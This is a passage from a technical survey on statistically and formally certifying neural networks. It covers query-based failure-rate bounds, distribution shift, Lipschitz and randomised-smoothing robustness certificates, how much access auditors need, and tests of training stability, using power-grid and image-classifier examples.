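Suppose the inspector draws $N$ inputs independently from some distribution and the model passes on all of them. If the model failed on a share $e$ or more of the inputs from that distribution, the chance of $N$ passes in a row would be at most $(1-e)^N$. The inspector can therefore claim a failure rate below $e$ with confidence $1-b$ once

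$$(1-e)^N\le b,\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad N\ \ge\ \frac{\ln(1/b)}{-\ln(1-e)}\ \approx\ \frac{\ln(1/b)}{e}.$$

For $e=0.001$ and $b=0.000001$, this takes 13,809 queries. Lowering the confidence to 95% reduces the number only to 2,995. To show a failure rate below one in a billion at 95% confidence, however, the inspector needs about 3 billion queries, or 35 days at a thousand queries per second. Low rates matter for systems that run constantly. An operator who computes a schedule every five minutes computes 105,120 a year, so a failure rate of 0.1% would still mean about 105 bad schedules a year.

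The number of queries needed does not depend on the number of inputs or the size of the model, so a grid with 99 loads needs no more queries than a grid with one. A single test can also cover every limit of a grid if the inspector counts a query as a failure whenever the resulting schedule breaks any limit.

The draws must not have been used in training. Venzke and colleagues drew 100,000 load combinations for each grid, but only the 20,000 they kept out of training can support a claim of this kind.

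The confidence level describes the procedure, not the individual model. With $b=0.05$, the procedure wrongly passes at most one in twenty models whose failure rate is $e$ or more. A short run of tests without failures is weak evidence that a model's failure rate is low. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *ProCerDCL*, a paper on testing compiled neural networks, that a model with a 1% failure rate still passes 100 independent tests in a row about 37% of the time.

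Checking that a failure rate is low takes far fewer queries than measuring the rate. Blohm (2025), in *Probabilistic Verification of Black-Box Systems*, a thesis from TU Wien, compares the two. The number of queries grows with $1/e$ for the check but with $1/e^2$ for an estimate with error $e$. By the estimation formula in the thesis, measuring a rate to within 0.001 at the confidence used above takes about 43.5 million queries instead of 13,809. (The thesis's closed formula for the check lacks a minus sign and would give a negative number of queries, but the inequality it comes from is correct.)

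### Bounding the size of the violations

The same calculation also bounds the size of violations. Each random draw has at least a 0.1% chance of reaching the violation level that the worst 0.1% of inputs reach, so the chance that 13,809 draws all stay below that level is at most one in a million. If any draw reaches it, the sampled maximum is at least that high. The inspector can therefore claim, with the same confidence as before, that at most 0.1% of inputs from the distribution produce a violation larger than the sampled maximum.

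This claim allows rare violations of any size. For any one of the 118-bus networks that Venzke and colleagues trained, we can say with 95% confidence that loads drawn in the same way have less than a 0.015% chance of causing a line violation larger than the largest one sampled. This is compatible with the worst-case violations, which were about 33 times as large on average. *Data-Driven Certification of Neural Networks with Random Input Noise* (Anderson and Sojoudi, 2020) states that, in general, a safety margin that may fail with some probability is never smaller than the worst-case margin, and that the two are equal when the allowed probability is zero.

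The scenario approach extends this reasoning from a single number to the solution of an optimisation problem. The inspector wants the smallest bound that holds for nearly all inputs, but solves the problem with only the sampled inputs as constraints. A theorem then gives the number of samples that makes the solution hold for nearly all unseen inputs as well. Sivaramakrishnan, Kalagarla and colleagues (2024), in *SAVER*, use the version

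$$N\ \ge\ \frac1e\cdot\frac{2.718}{1.718}\,\Bigl(\ln\frac1b+n\Bigr),$$

where $n$ is the number of quantities that the optimisation chooses and the constraints must be convex in those quantities. If the only unknown is a bound on the violation, then $n=1$ and the solution is simply the sampled maximum. The theorem is more useful for shapes. To find a circle that contains nearly all of a network's two-dimensional outputs, the inspector has to choose two coordinates for the centre and a radius, so $n=3$. For $e=b=0.001$, this raises the number of samples from 12,510 to 15,674.

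The SAVER toolbox offers a second method, which estimates the whole distribution of the constrained quantity to within a stated error. The table compares how many samples the two methods need for three requirements at 99.9% confidence. As in the paper's examples, the second method's error is set equal to the allowed failure rate.

| Allowed failure rate | No-failure formula | Scenario approach | Estimating the distribution |
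|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 6,905 | 12,510 | 3,800,452 |
| 1% | 688 | 1,251 | 38,005 |
| 10% | 66 | 126 | 381 |

The last row comes from a simulated aircraft that steers along a runway using a neural network and noisy camera images. It starts 5 metres off the centreline and should be within 1 metre of it after taxiing 100 metres, in at least 90% of runs. Sivaramakrishnan and colleagues ran the simulator 381 times in two hours and concluded that the aircraft does not meet this requirement. The scenario approach supports a limit of 2.25 metres instead. The estimated distribution gives 1.9 metres, the distance within which 90% of the sampled runs stayed. Because the method allows an error of ten percentage points, this result proves only that at least 80% of all runs stay within 1.9 metres.

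A failed scenario test leaves the requirement unproven but does not refute it. A single bad run out of 126 pushes the sampled maximum above the limit, even if the true failure rate is well below 10%.

Conformal prediction uses the ranks of the samples. Suppose an inspector has measured the violation at 999 random loads and will draw one more load in the same way. Before anyone sees the values, each of the 1,000 loads is equally likely to have the largest violation, so the chance that the new violation exceeds all the others is at most 0.1%. By the same reasoning, the new violation is no larger than the 950th smallest measured value with a probability of at least 95%. The method requires only that the order of the draws carries no information, a weaker condition than independence.

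The probability in a conformal guarantee is taken over the random draw of both the 999 loads and the new one. Once the inspector has drawn the 999 loads, the true rate at which later violations exceed the maximum may be above 0.1%. For a continuous distribution, the chance of this is $0.999^{999}$, or 37%. Limiting that chance to 0.1% requires the 6,905 samples in the table. The conformal guarantee suits a user who regularly collects new samples, but a certificate that stays with one model for years should state the confidence separately.

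### When deployment inputs follow another distribution

All these guarantees hold for inputs from the distribution that the inspector sampled. If no set of inputs is more than ten times as likely in operation as in the test, the failure rate in operation is at most ten times the certified rate. But no such factor exists if operation includes loads that the test distribution never produces, and the factor may be enormous for loads that it almost never produces. The bound of 0.015% for the 118-bus networks does not usefully limit the failure rate on a day when every load is near its peak, because the samples include almost no such days.

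Li and colleagues measured how much the choice of input distribution can affect the results. They studied a compiler, a program that translates a trained model into faster code for a particular chip. The compiler had a known bug that changed how the model resampled images. The bug altered 0.52% of the predictions on 10,000 ordinary test images, but 6.5% of those on random perturbations of 30 of these images.

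Widening the domain can lower a failure rate, though it can never lower the worst-case violation. In an example from the same paper, a model fails whenever its single input lies between 1 and 2 or between −2 and −1. If the inspector samples evenly between −2 and 2, half of the tests fail. If the range is −20 to 20, only 5% fail. A probabilistic certificate therefore needs to specify the distribution as precisely as a worst-case certificate specifies the domain, and an operator should ask for separate tests of ordinary days and peak days.

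*Probabilistic ML Verification via Weighted Model Integration* (Morettin, Passerini and Sebastiani, 2024) makes the input distribution part of the formal requirement. The method uses the model's internals and computes the probability of failure by integrating over the inputs that cause it, so it has no sampling error if the integration is exact. The result still depends on whether the stated distribution matches the inputs the model receives in operation, and the method does not yet scale to large models.

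### Assuming a limit on how fast the output changes

A limit on the rate of change can turn queries into a worst-case bound without any probabilities. Suppose the output changes by at most $L$ times the distance between two inputs. A test at $x_i$ then limits the output at every other input $x$:

$$f(x)\le f(x_i)+L\,\lVert x-x_i\rVert.$$

If every input in the domain is within a distance $r$ of some tested input, the worst-case violation is at most the sampled maximum plus $Lr$. (When the sampled maximum is zero, the inspector can do better by using the margin by which each test stayed below the limit.)

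The two-neuron network has a rate of 1. The largest gap between the four tests runs from 0.25 to 0.75, and the output is 0.25 at both ends. The point furthest from any test is 0.5, where the output can be at most $0.25+0.25=0.5$. This bound equals the true maximum, so four tests and the correct rate are enough to certify the exact worst-case violation of 0.1. With a valid but loose rate of 2, the same tests give a bound of 0.75 on the output and 0.35 on the violation.

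The number of queries grows rapidly with the number of inputs. Testing ten points per axis takes 10 queries with one input but $10^{20}$ with 20 inputs, which would take more than 3,000 years at a billion queries per second. Even then, if each input ranges from 0 to 1 and the inspector tests the centre of every grid cell, the corners of each cell are a straight-line distance of 0.22 from the nearest test point, so the bound would still include an allowance of 0.22 times the rate.

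Choosing the queries more cleverly does not avoid this growth in the worst case. If the tests leave a gap of radius $r$, a function with rate $L$ can have the same value at every tested point and still rise by $Lr$ in the gap. A method that uses only the answers and the rate cannot rule out this function, so its queries must cover the whole domain. The random tests described above avoid this growth because their guarantee allows the model to fail on a small share of inputs.

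The inspector also needs a valid rate. The steepest slope between any two tested points is a natural estimate, but it can be too low and never too high. For the network with the added spike, the steepest slope among the four tests is 1, so an inspector who used it would certify a maximum output of 0.5, when the true maximum is 1.4. The true rate is 101, which gives a valid bound of 25.5, but that is too loose to be useful. Statistical methods can improve the estimate, but they again need an assumption about how steep the untested parts of the function may be.

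*PAC One-Step Safety Certification for Black-Box Discrete-Time Stochastic Systems* (2025) draws a similar conclusion for physical systems with random disturbances. Some earlier methods gave strong safety guarantees from data but needed to know certain constants of the system in advance. The paper argues that such guarantees are generally infeasible without these constants, and proposes a method that doesn't need them. For a neural network, an inspector with access to the weights can compute a valid limit on its rate of change, as the next section explains.

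### Recent probabilistic verifiers

The no-failure formula fixes the number of tests in advance and allows no failures, but newer verifiers relax both conditions. Compiling a classifier changes the order of arithmetic and therefore the rounding, so Li and colleagues check whether a compiled image or text classifier still gives the same label as the original. Their method runs both versions on random perturbations of one input and reassesses the evidence as results arrive. It accepts the compiled version when it can show that the disagreement rate is at most a given threshold, and rejects it when it can show that the rate exceeds the threshold by a given margin. If it reaches a maximum number of perturbations first, it returns no verdict.

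An inspector who calculates an ordinary 99% confidence bound after every test, and stops as soon as the result looks good, will be wrong more than 1% of the time. To correct for this, Li and colleagues use bounds that hold at all the checks together.

The tests covered 21 combinations of model and dataset, each with two compilers and 20 inputs, at a threshold of 0.1%. Of the 840 cases, the method accepted 817, rejected 4 and gave no verdict on 19. The median number of draws was 13,312, whereas the no-failure formula would require 4,603 at the default error limit of 1% per verdict. The extra draws let the method accept a model despite a few disagreements and stop early when there are many. Because the error limit applies to each verdict separately, the guarantee would allow about eight wrong acceptances on average across 840 cases.

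A stricter threshold made the task much harder. For one classifier of small colour photographs, the method accepted 48 of 50 inputs at a threshold of 0.1%, after an average of about 38,000 draws. At 0.01%, it accepted only 1 of the 50, after an average of about 2 million draws. When the researchers halved the size of the perturbations, it accepted all 50 at the stricter threshold, with about 130,000 draws each.

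They also imitated a faulty compiler by altering the weights in one layer. Altering them by 20% changed only one of 1,000 predictions on ordinary test images, but the method rejected the compiled model on 16 of 30 inputs. Altering them by 2% changed no test predictions. It raised the disagreement rate by about half, but the rate stayed below 0.1%, and the method accepted the model on 26 of the 30 inputs. Both outcomes are correct under the guarantee, which covers only rates above the chosen threshold.

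Other work tests many properties with a single sample of inputs. Blohm, Indri and colleagues (2025), in *Probably Approximately Global Robustness Certification*, study how far an image classifier's input can move before the predicted class changes. For each sampled input, they record this distance and the classifier's confidence in its prediction. They then ask how often the classifier is highly confident in a prediction that a small change to the input would alter, and they do this for every cutoff for "highly confident" and "small" at once.

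Reusing the data in this way normally weakens a guarantee, because with enough definitions, one may fit the sample by luck. Blohm and colleagues use a result from learning theory that covers all the definitions at once. By their formula, certifying a failure rate of 0.1% with a one-in-a-million chance of error requires about 110,900 samples, eight times as many as for a single property. This number doesn't depend on the size of the model or the number of inputs.

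For each sample, however, the inspector needs the distance to the nearest input that the classifier labels differently. A formal verifier can compute this distance but needs access to the weights. With only query access, the inspector has to search for such an input and may miss the nearest one, which makes the classifier look more robust than it is. The statistical guarantee then covers only the distances the search would find.

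### How much access an inspector should have

The calculations so far assume that the vendor's server always runs the same model and that nobody designed the model to deceive the inspector. Theory shows that a dishonest maker can hide failures from any inspection that relies on queries alone. *Efficient Public Verification of Private ML via Regularization* (Bell, Thudi and colleagues, 2026) proves this for privacy guarantees under a standard cryptographic assumption.

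Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, argue that auditors of AI systems in general, including large language models, need more than queries even when the developer is honest. There are so many possible inputs that auditors have to guess which ones are relevant, and their results depend on those guesses. With queries alone, auditors also cannot examine parts of the system separately, for example a language model without the filter that screens its answers. A developer who knows the tests can adjust the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault.

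An auditor who has the weights can use gradients to search for failures more efficiently, study the internal computations, and train the model further to see whether it has harmful abilities it does not normally show. Casper and colleagues also ask for access to documentation, training data and the developer's own test results. At a minimum, they want every audit report to state what access the auditors had.

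In *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, Cen and Alur (2024) argue that every auditor should get at least query access. It protects trade secrets and personal data and takes fewer resources than deeper inspection. The same audit can also work for different models and remain usable after the developer changes the training process. Cen and Alur accept that queries are not always sufficient, since queries do not reveal a developer's intentions or whether it followed good practice. In those cases they would add limited further access, such as the probabilities behind a model's answers, but they consider access to the whole training process often unnecessary.

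Cen and Alur also propose treating an audit as a statistical test, with a starting presumption and a burden of proof. The choice of presumption has a large effect on the result. With the no-failure formula, the auditor presumes that the model fails too often until the tests show otherwise. Under the opposite presumption, a model with a failure rate of 1% would usually pass an audit of 100 tests, because it would fail no more than three of them at least 95% of the time.

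The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest, since both accept that some questions require more than queries. Queries alone cannot give a worst-case bound unless someone supplies a valid limit on how fast the model's output can change and the domain has few dimensions. The argument that verification takes too much computation is weak for small networks that schedule power grids. Venzke and colleagues computed a worst-case violation in a few minutes on a laptop, less time than many query campaigns would take. The argument is stronger for large models, for which no verifier can yet compute useful bounds over a wide domain.

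Confidentiality is a more serious obstacle, but it can be reduced. Casper and colleagues describe interfaces that let an auditor run any computation on a model without copying its weights, as well as secure rooms and legal agreements. Cryptographic proofs could go further and let a maker prove a property without revealing the model. Bell and colleagues used such proofs to show that training had protected the privacy of the people in the data, while keeping the model and the data secret from the verifier. On a dataset the size of a standard collection of handwritten digits, their verification took 3 hours on a laptop, compared with about 100 hours for an earlier method. The model was a logistic regression, far simpler than a neural network, and the maker had to take part in the proof.

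## Certifying that small changes move predictions little

Anyone with access to a model's weights can compute a valid limit on how fast its output changes as its input changes. This limit can be used to turn query results into a worst-case bound. It also caps how much a small input change, such as an error in a measured load or a deliberate change to an image, can move the prediction.

Weight access hardly helps with algorithmic stability, which concerns changes to the training data instead of the input.

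### The steepest slope of a network

The Lipschitz constant of a function $f$ on a domain is the smallest number $L$ for which

$$|f(x)-f(x')|\le L\,\lVert x-x'\rVert$$

holds for every pair of inputs in the domain. For a network with a single input, it is the steepest slope of the graph.

The quickest way to bound a network's Lipschitz constant is layer by layer. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) uses the rule that the Lipschitz constant of a chain of functions is at most the product of their separate constants. The constant of a weight matrix is its norm, the largest factor by which it can lengthen a vector. A ReLU never moves two values further apart, so its constant is 1.

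In the earlier two-neuron network $f(x)=\max(0,x)-2\max(0,x-0.5)$, with $x$ between 0 and 1, changing $x$ by $t$ changes the inputs of both neurons by $t$, which is a vector of length $\sqrt2\,|t|$. The output weights are 1 and $-2$, so the second layer can lengthen a vector by a factor of at most $\sqrt{1+4}=\sqrt5$. Multiplying the two factors gives an upper bound of $\sqrt{10}$, or about 3.16, on the Lipschitz constant. The true constant is 1, because the slope of $f$ is 1 below 0.5 and $-1$ above it.

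The product is too high because it combines worst cases that never occur together. The second layer's output changes most when one neuron rises while the other falls twice as much, but in this network the neurons never move in opposite directions. Depth makes the problem worse. Applying $2f$ three times in a row gives a function whose steepest slope is 8, but the product of the norms is about 253.

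A loose constant can make queries useless. With a rate of 3.16 instead of 1, the four tests at 0, 0.25, 0.75 and 1 only show that $f$ stays below $0.25+3.16\cdot0.25=1.04$. This bounds the violation at 0.64 instead of 0.1, a looser bound than the 0.6 that interval arithmetic gave without any tests.

### Tighter bounds for an existing network

The slope of a ReLU network at a given input depends on which neurons are active there. In the example, the slope is $r_1-2r_2$, where $r_1$ and $r_2$ are each 1 if the corresponding neuron is active and 0 if it is inactive. If nothing more is known about the neurons, the slope lies between $-2$ and 1, so the Lipschitz constant is at most 2. But the first neuron is always active in this domain, so the slope is $1-2r_2$, which lies between $-1$ and 1. This lowers the bound to 1, which is exact.

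Verifiers compute the neurons' ranges anyway, so this improvement takes little extra work. In deeper networks, the inspector can carry ranges of possible slopes from layer to layer, as interval arithmetic does with ranges of values. The states $r_1$ and $r_2$ are also the binary variables of the mixed-integer program described earlier, so a solver can search for the steepest slope directly. The search becomes slow in deep networks, where the slope contains products of many binary variables.

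A smaller domain can also lower the constant. The network with the added spike between 0.59 and 0.61 has a constant of 101 over the whole domain, but below 0.59, where the three extra neurons are inactive, the constant is still 1. An inspector making a claim about inputs near a given point needs only the slopes in that neighbourhood.

### From a slope to a robustness radius

Suppose an operator uses the two-neuron network as a classifier that answers "over the limit" when $f(x)$ exceeds 0.4. A classifier is locally robust at an input $x$, with radius $r$, if it gives the same answer for every input within a distance $r$ of $x$. Such a radius follows directly from a Lipschitz bound $K$. The output has to travel the whole distance from $f(x)$ to the threshold before the answer can change, so

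$$r=\frac{|f(x)-0.4|}{K}$$

is safe. At $x=0.25$ the distance to the threshold is 0.15. With $K=1$ the certified radius is 0.15, which is exact, because $f$ reaches 0.4 at $x=0.4$. With $K=\sqrt{10}$ it shrinks to 0.047. If there are more than two classes, Hu and colleagues compare the predicted class with each of its rivals and keep the smallest radius.

The radius limits the Euclidean length of the whole change. On a grid with 99 loads, a radius of 10 MW allows one load to change by 10 MW or all of them by about 1 MW each.

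Rescaling the weights doesn't increase the radius. Dividing the output weights and the threshold by $\sqrt{10}$ lowers the product of the norms to 1, but it also shrinks the distance to the threshold by the same factor, so the radius stays the same. A larger radius requires a network whose layers use more of the slope their norms permit.

Hu and colleagues build such networks from orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect vectors without changing their length. Each matrix has norm 1, so the product of the norms is 1 at any depth. Between the matrices, the network shifts parts of the image by one position and replaces some values with their absolute values. Neither step can increase a distance, and the absolute value preserves the size of a negative number, whereas a ReLU would set the number to zero. Each training update turns the matrices slightly, using a few matrix multiplications to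 approximate the exact rotation. The approximation errors accumulate, so once per pass through the data the program replaces each matrix with the nearest orthogonal one.

This approach does not help with a network already trained in the usual way. But it makes inspection very easy, since an inspector with access to the weights can confirm that a matrix is orthogonal by multiplying it by its transpose.

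### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing certifies a radius using only queries to the model. The inspector adds random noise to the input many times, asks the model to classify each noisy copy and takes the majority answer. *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (2025) describes the method as turning any classifier into a smoothed version of itself.

The noise is Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma$ in every input. Let $p$ be the probability that the model gives the majority class on a noisy copy of the input. A theorem that Cohen and colleagues proved in 2019, restated by Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, implies that the majority class stays the same within a radius of

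$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p),$$

provided that $p$ is above one half. Here $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. Its value at 0.99 is 2.326, because a standard normal variable stays below 2.326 in 99% of draws. With $\sigma=0.5$ and $p=0.99$, the radius is therefore 1.16. The full theorem also uses the probability of the runner-up class, which can give a larger radius when there are more than two classes.

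The formula can be derived from a model with a flat boundary between two classes. If the input is 1.16 from the boundary, the noise carries it across only when it exceeds 2.326 standard deviations in that direction, which happens 1% of the time. This share rises as the input moves towards the boundary, reaching 50% at the boundary itself. A flat boundary is the worst case, so for any other model with the same $p$, the input can move at least as far before the majority changes.

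The inspector has to estimate $p$ from a sample. *Position* (2025), a paper on the limits of certified robustness, gives the formula with confidence bounds in place of the true probabilities. If 9,900 of 10,000 noisy copies receive the majority class, $p$ is at least about 0.9865 with 99.9% confidence, and the certified radius drops from 1.16 to 1.11. Even if all 10,000 copies agree, the bound on $p$ is 0.9993, so the inspector cannot certify a radius above 1.60 with this noise level and sample size. More noise raises this limit but makes the images harder to classify.

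The confidence applies to each certificate separately, so an operator who certifies many answers should expect a few invalid certificates.

### What smoothing leaves uncertified

The certificate applies to the smoothed classifier, and the original model may behave quite differently. Suppose a model with one input predicts "unsafe" between 0.29 and 0.31 and "safe" everywhere else. With $\sigma=0.5$, noisy copies of the input 0.3 fall in that interval only 1.6% of the time, so the smoothed classifier predicts "safe" at 0.3, with a certified radius of 1.07. This is an improvement if the original model was wrong about the interval, but if those inputs really are unsafe, the smoothed classifier misclassifies them and its certificate is still valid.

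The guarantee applies only to the smoothed classifier, so the vendor must deliver that version and the user must run it. Each prediction then requires many queries to the original model.

The same averaging works for a model that outputs a number. If a generator setting always lies between 0 and 100 MW, its average over Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ has a Lipschitz constant of at most $100/(\sigma\sqrt{2\pi})$. If the noise on each load has a standard deviation of 5 MW, this bound is about 8 MW of output per MW of input. An inspector who can only query the model can use this bound, but it again applies only to the averaged model, and sampling adds error to each computed average.

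### Certified accuracies in 2025 and 2026

Ordinary classifiers do badly on noisy images, so Hedayatnia and colleagues first pass each noisy copy through a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise. The diffusion model sometimes estimates the noise wrongly and returns an image unlike those the classifier was trained on. The researchers therefore search for the noise that produces the denoised images on which the classifier does worst, and train the classifier further on those images.

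The table compares the results of Hedayatnia and colleagues with those of Hu and colleagues' networks. CIFAR-10 contains small photographs in ten classes, and ImageNet contains larger photographs in a thousand classes. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the model classifies correctly with a certified radius at least as large as the stated radius.

| Images | Method | Radius | Accuracy on unaltered images | Certified accuracy |
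|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | smoothing | 0.25 | 75.2% | 69.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | Lipschitz bound | 0.28 | 92.7% | 68.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | Lipschitz bound | 0.42 | 92.7% | 55.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | smoothing | 0.50 | 75.2% | 62.8% |
| ImageNet | Lipschitz bound | 1.0 | 41.0% | 22.4% |
| ImageNet | smoothing | 1.0 | 79% | 64% |

On CIFAR-10, the Lipschitz network certifies about as many images as smoothing does at the small radius and is far more accurate on unaltered images, but smoothing does better at larger radii. On ImageNet, smoothing leads by more than 40 percentage points. Its ImageNet figures come from only 100 images, so each has a margin of error of up to about 10 points, which is too small to explain the gap. Differences in training may explain part of it, since the smoothed classifier uses a pretrained image model and a separate denoiser with 552 million parameters.

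Smoothing needs about 10,000 runs of both networks for each certificate and can be wrong with a probability of 0.1%. A Lipschitz certificate needs one run and has no sampling error.

Certification only requires querying the classifier, but the best results required access to the classifier to train it further. A pretrained classifier not adapted to the denoiser had a certified accuracy of 54% on ImageNet at radius 1. Training on randomly chosen noise raised this to 59%, and training on the most confusing noise raised it to 64%. The test set had 100 images, so each five-point gain is weak evidence by itself.

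Larger networks have raised the certified accuracy of the Lipschitz approach, but by more at some radii than at others. At radius 1 on ImageNet, Hu and colleagues raised it from 14.2% to 22.4% with a network of 2 billion parameters. At a radius of 0.14 they reached 41.2%, while an earlier network with 86 million parameters had reached 40.7% using synthetic training images.

All these radii are small in visual terms. A change of length 1, spread evenly over a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, alters each colour value by less than one of its 255 steps. Brightening the whole image by ten steps is a change of length 15, far larger than any radius in the table.

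### Stability of a training procedure

Algorithmic stability compares two models. Kim and Barber (2022), in *Black-box tests for algorithmic stability*, train one model on $n$ examples and another on the same examples without the last one. They use the same random seed for both, so that chance differences in training don't affect the comparison. The procedure is $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-stable if

$$\Pr\bigl(|\hat\mu_n(X)-\hat\mu_{n-1}(X)|>\varepsilon\bigr)\le\delta,$$

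where $\hat\mu_n$ and $\hat\mu_{n-1}$ are the two fitted models and $X$ is a new input. The probability covers the draw of the training data, the new input and the seed. With $\varepsilon=1$ MW and $\delta=0.1$, for example, removing one example may change a predicted generator setting by more than 1 MW in at most 10% of cases.

Some procedures are stable because of how they work. A nearest-neighbour method predicts the average of the $k$ training examples closest to the new input, so removing an example matters only if it is one of those $k$. With 1,000 examples and $k=5$, a randomly chosen example has a 0.5% chance of being among them.

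Statisticians care about stability most when data are scarce. With too few examples to hold some back for testing, they can still bound a model's prediction error by leaving out one example at a time, but the usual guarantees assume that the training procedure is stable. Stability may be too hard to prove from a neural network's training code, so the natural alternative is to test for it.

### Testing stability by retraining

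In Kim and Barber's test, the inspector splits the data into disjoint portions of $n$ examples, each with one new input. For each portion, the inspector trains one model on all $n$ examples and another without the last, then records whether their predictions for the new input differ by more than $\varepsilon$. Because the portions share no data, the results are independent, and the number of large differences follows a binomial distribution. The inspector declares the training procedure stable if that number is low enough.

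This is the no-failure calculation from the previous section, with a whole training set in place of a single query. To rule out an instability rate of 10% or more with a 10% risk of error, the inspector needs 22 portions without a large difference, since $0.9^{22}$ is just below 0.1. With fewer portions, even a perfect result is too weak, so the inspector must sometimes withhold approval at random to keep the risk of a false approval at 10%.

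Using each example only once looks wasteful. An inspector could reshuffle the data, draw overlapping samples or simulate new examples, and retrain thousands of times. Kim and Barber prove that this gains almost nothing if the test must be valid for every training procedure and every data distribution. Let $\alpha$ be the permitted risk of declaring an unstable procedure stable, and let $\delta^\star$ be the true probability of a large difference. The chance that any such test recognises a stable procedure is at most

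$$\alpha\left(\frac{1-\delta^\star}{1-\delta}\right)^{\kappa},$$

or 1 if the formula gives more. Here $\kappa$ is roughly the number of disjoint portions that the data allow. The table shows the limit for $\alpha=\delta=0.1$.

| Disjoint portions | Procedure with no large differences | Procedure with large differences in 5% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.1% | 10.6% |
| 5 | 16.9% | 13.1% |
| 10 | 28.7% | 17.2% |
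| 20 | 82.3% | 29.5% |

An inspector who ignored the data and randomly declared one procedure in ten stable would already reach 10%. With a single portion, the best possible test is barely better. The simple test on disjoint portions reaches every figure in the table, so no other test can beat it in these cases.

The limit matters when more examples cannot be generated, as with records of real blackouts. Venzke and colleagues trained their grid networks on 80,000 of 100,000 solved examples, so $\kappa$ is 1.25 and the chance of recognising even a perfectly stable procedure is at most 11.4%. But a solver produced these examples and can produce more. With 1.76 million examples and 44 training runs, an inspector could carry out the test on 22 portions of 80,000 examples each.

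### Why no test can avoid the limit

The proof constructs an unstable procedure that the inspector can't tell apart from the stable one. If the outputs in the training data are real numbers, there are so many possible values that the inspector will almost certainly never try some particular value $y^\star$. The unstable procedure behaves like the stable one unless $y^\star$ appears among the $n$ training examples, in which case the model's predictions jump. The proof also changes the data so that a small share $c$ of the examples has the output $y^\star$.

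Suppose $n=1{,}000$ and the original procedure was perfectly stable. If $y^\star$ makes up about one in 9,500 examples, a training set contains it slightly more than 10% of the time, so the altered procedure is unstable at $\delta=0.1$. A valid test approves the altered procedure with probability at most 10%.

But if the inspector has only 1,000 examples, there is an almost 90% chance that $y^\star$ isn't among them. In that case, every training run gives the same result as the original procedure would, and the inspector reaches the same verdict. If the inspector approves the original procedure with probability $q$, the inspector approves the altered procedure with probability about $0.9\,q$ or more. This probability must not exceed 10%, so $q$ is at most 11.1%, the first figure in the table.

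The value $y^\star$ plays the same role as the narrow spike between two tested inputs in the previous section. Reading the weights exposed that spike, but Kim and Barber show that reading the weights of every fitted model leaves the limit here almost unchanged. This holds even if the inspector knows that the procedure only produces linear functions, because the risk comes from how the procedure reacts to data it has not yet seen.

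### Limited budgets for training and evaluation

The argument needs a value that the inspector never tries, which may not exist if the data can take only a few values. Luo and Barber (2024), in *Is Algorithmic Stability Testable?*, extend the theorem to such cases and to inspectors who can afford only a limited amount of training. They measure the training budget $B$ as the total number of examples across all training runs, and show that the chance of recognising a stable procedure is also at most

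$$\alpha\left(\frac{1-\delta^\star}{1-\delta}\right)^{B/n}.$$

If an inspector can train a model on $n$ examples only twice, $B/n=2$. With $\alpha=\delta=0.1$, the chance of certifying stability is then at most 12.3%, however much data there is. For a model that takes months to train, the computing budget may therefore matter more than the amount of data.

When the data take few values, the inspector may be able to try them all. Suppose a network labels grid states as safe or unsafe, and the inspector has 1,000 labelled states, 9,000 unlabelled ones and a large training budget, with $n=1{,}000$. The inspector can easily try both labels, so the shortage of labelled states no longer limits the test. But the loads are still continuous, so the 10,000 available states limit the chance of certifying stability to at most about 29%, compared with 11.1% for a network trained to predict real numbers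 from the same data. Rounding the loads to finitely many values would not help, because the number of combinations would far exceed any training budget.

Luo and Barber also consider an inspector who can only query the fitted models. They point out that even computing the Lipschitz constant of a deep network is hard, so access to the weights may help little in practice. A limited number of queries restricts the test further unless training and evaluation together can cover a substantial part of the input space.

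They describe the simple test as nearly optimal when the budget is small, but their count omits half of the training. Each portion needs one run on $n$ examples and another on $n-1$, so a budget of $20n$ is enough for 10 portions. For a perfectly stable procedure, the test then succeeds 28.7% of the time, while their upper limit is 82.3%, so a better test may exist.

### What an auditor can still conclude

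Inspecting a finished model cannot establish whether its training was stable. One training procedure might ignore its data and always return the same weights. Another might return those weights for the actual training set but quite different ones if any example is missing. Only the first procedure is perfectly stable, but both produce the same model from the actual training set.

Instability is easier to demonstrate than stability. If the procedure is stable with $\delta=0.1$, a large difference occurs on one fresh portion of data at most 10% of the time, so observing one is evidence against stability. Several large differences in a few portions can be enough to reject stability.

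An auditor with the training data and code can also make a narrower claim about the actual dataset. The auditor removes one randomly chosen example, retrains, compares the two models on a new input, and repeats this with a new random choice each time. If none of 29 retrainings changes the prediction by more than $\varepsilon$, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that fewer than 10% of such removals would do so. This claim holds only for that dataset and random seed, not for the datasets the vendor will use to train later models. Kim and Barber suggest a related property that fixes the observed data and treats only one further example as random. They expect it may be easier to test, but leave the question open.

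A developer can build in stability, rather than test for it, by training many models on altered versions of the data and averaging their predictions. *Algorithmic stability via ensembling* (2026) gives a general way to calculate how much stability this averaging guarantees for any underlying procedure. Luo and Barber warn that training each model on only part of the data can waste information.

*Evaluating Ensemble Methods for Algorithmic Stability Under Data Perturbations* (2026) measured the effect of averaging models on a neural network that infers causes of death from interviews. When the researchers removed single training examples, averaging reduced the mean instability score of the predicted class from 0.155 to 0.011, while accuracy was almost unchanged, going from 58.1% to 59.0%. The maximum score fell only from 0.986 to 0.908, because a tiny change can still alter the prediction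 when two classes are nearly tied. It fell to 0.022 when the averaged model could return more than one class in such cases. The stability guarantees cover the averaged model, so a vendor who delivers only one of its component models cannot claim them.

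## Certifying that a system steered by a neural network settles

Closed-loop stability depends on both the network and the machine it steers, because each output affects the next input. A controller that always gives the same output has perfect prediction stability, but it would let a balancing robot fall over. To certify closed-loop stability, an inspector needs the network's weights and a mathematical model of the machine.

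### The feedback loop

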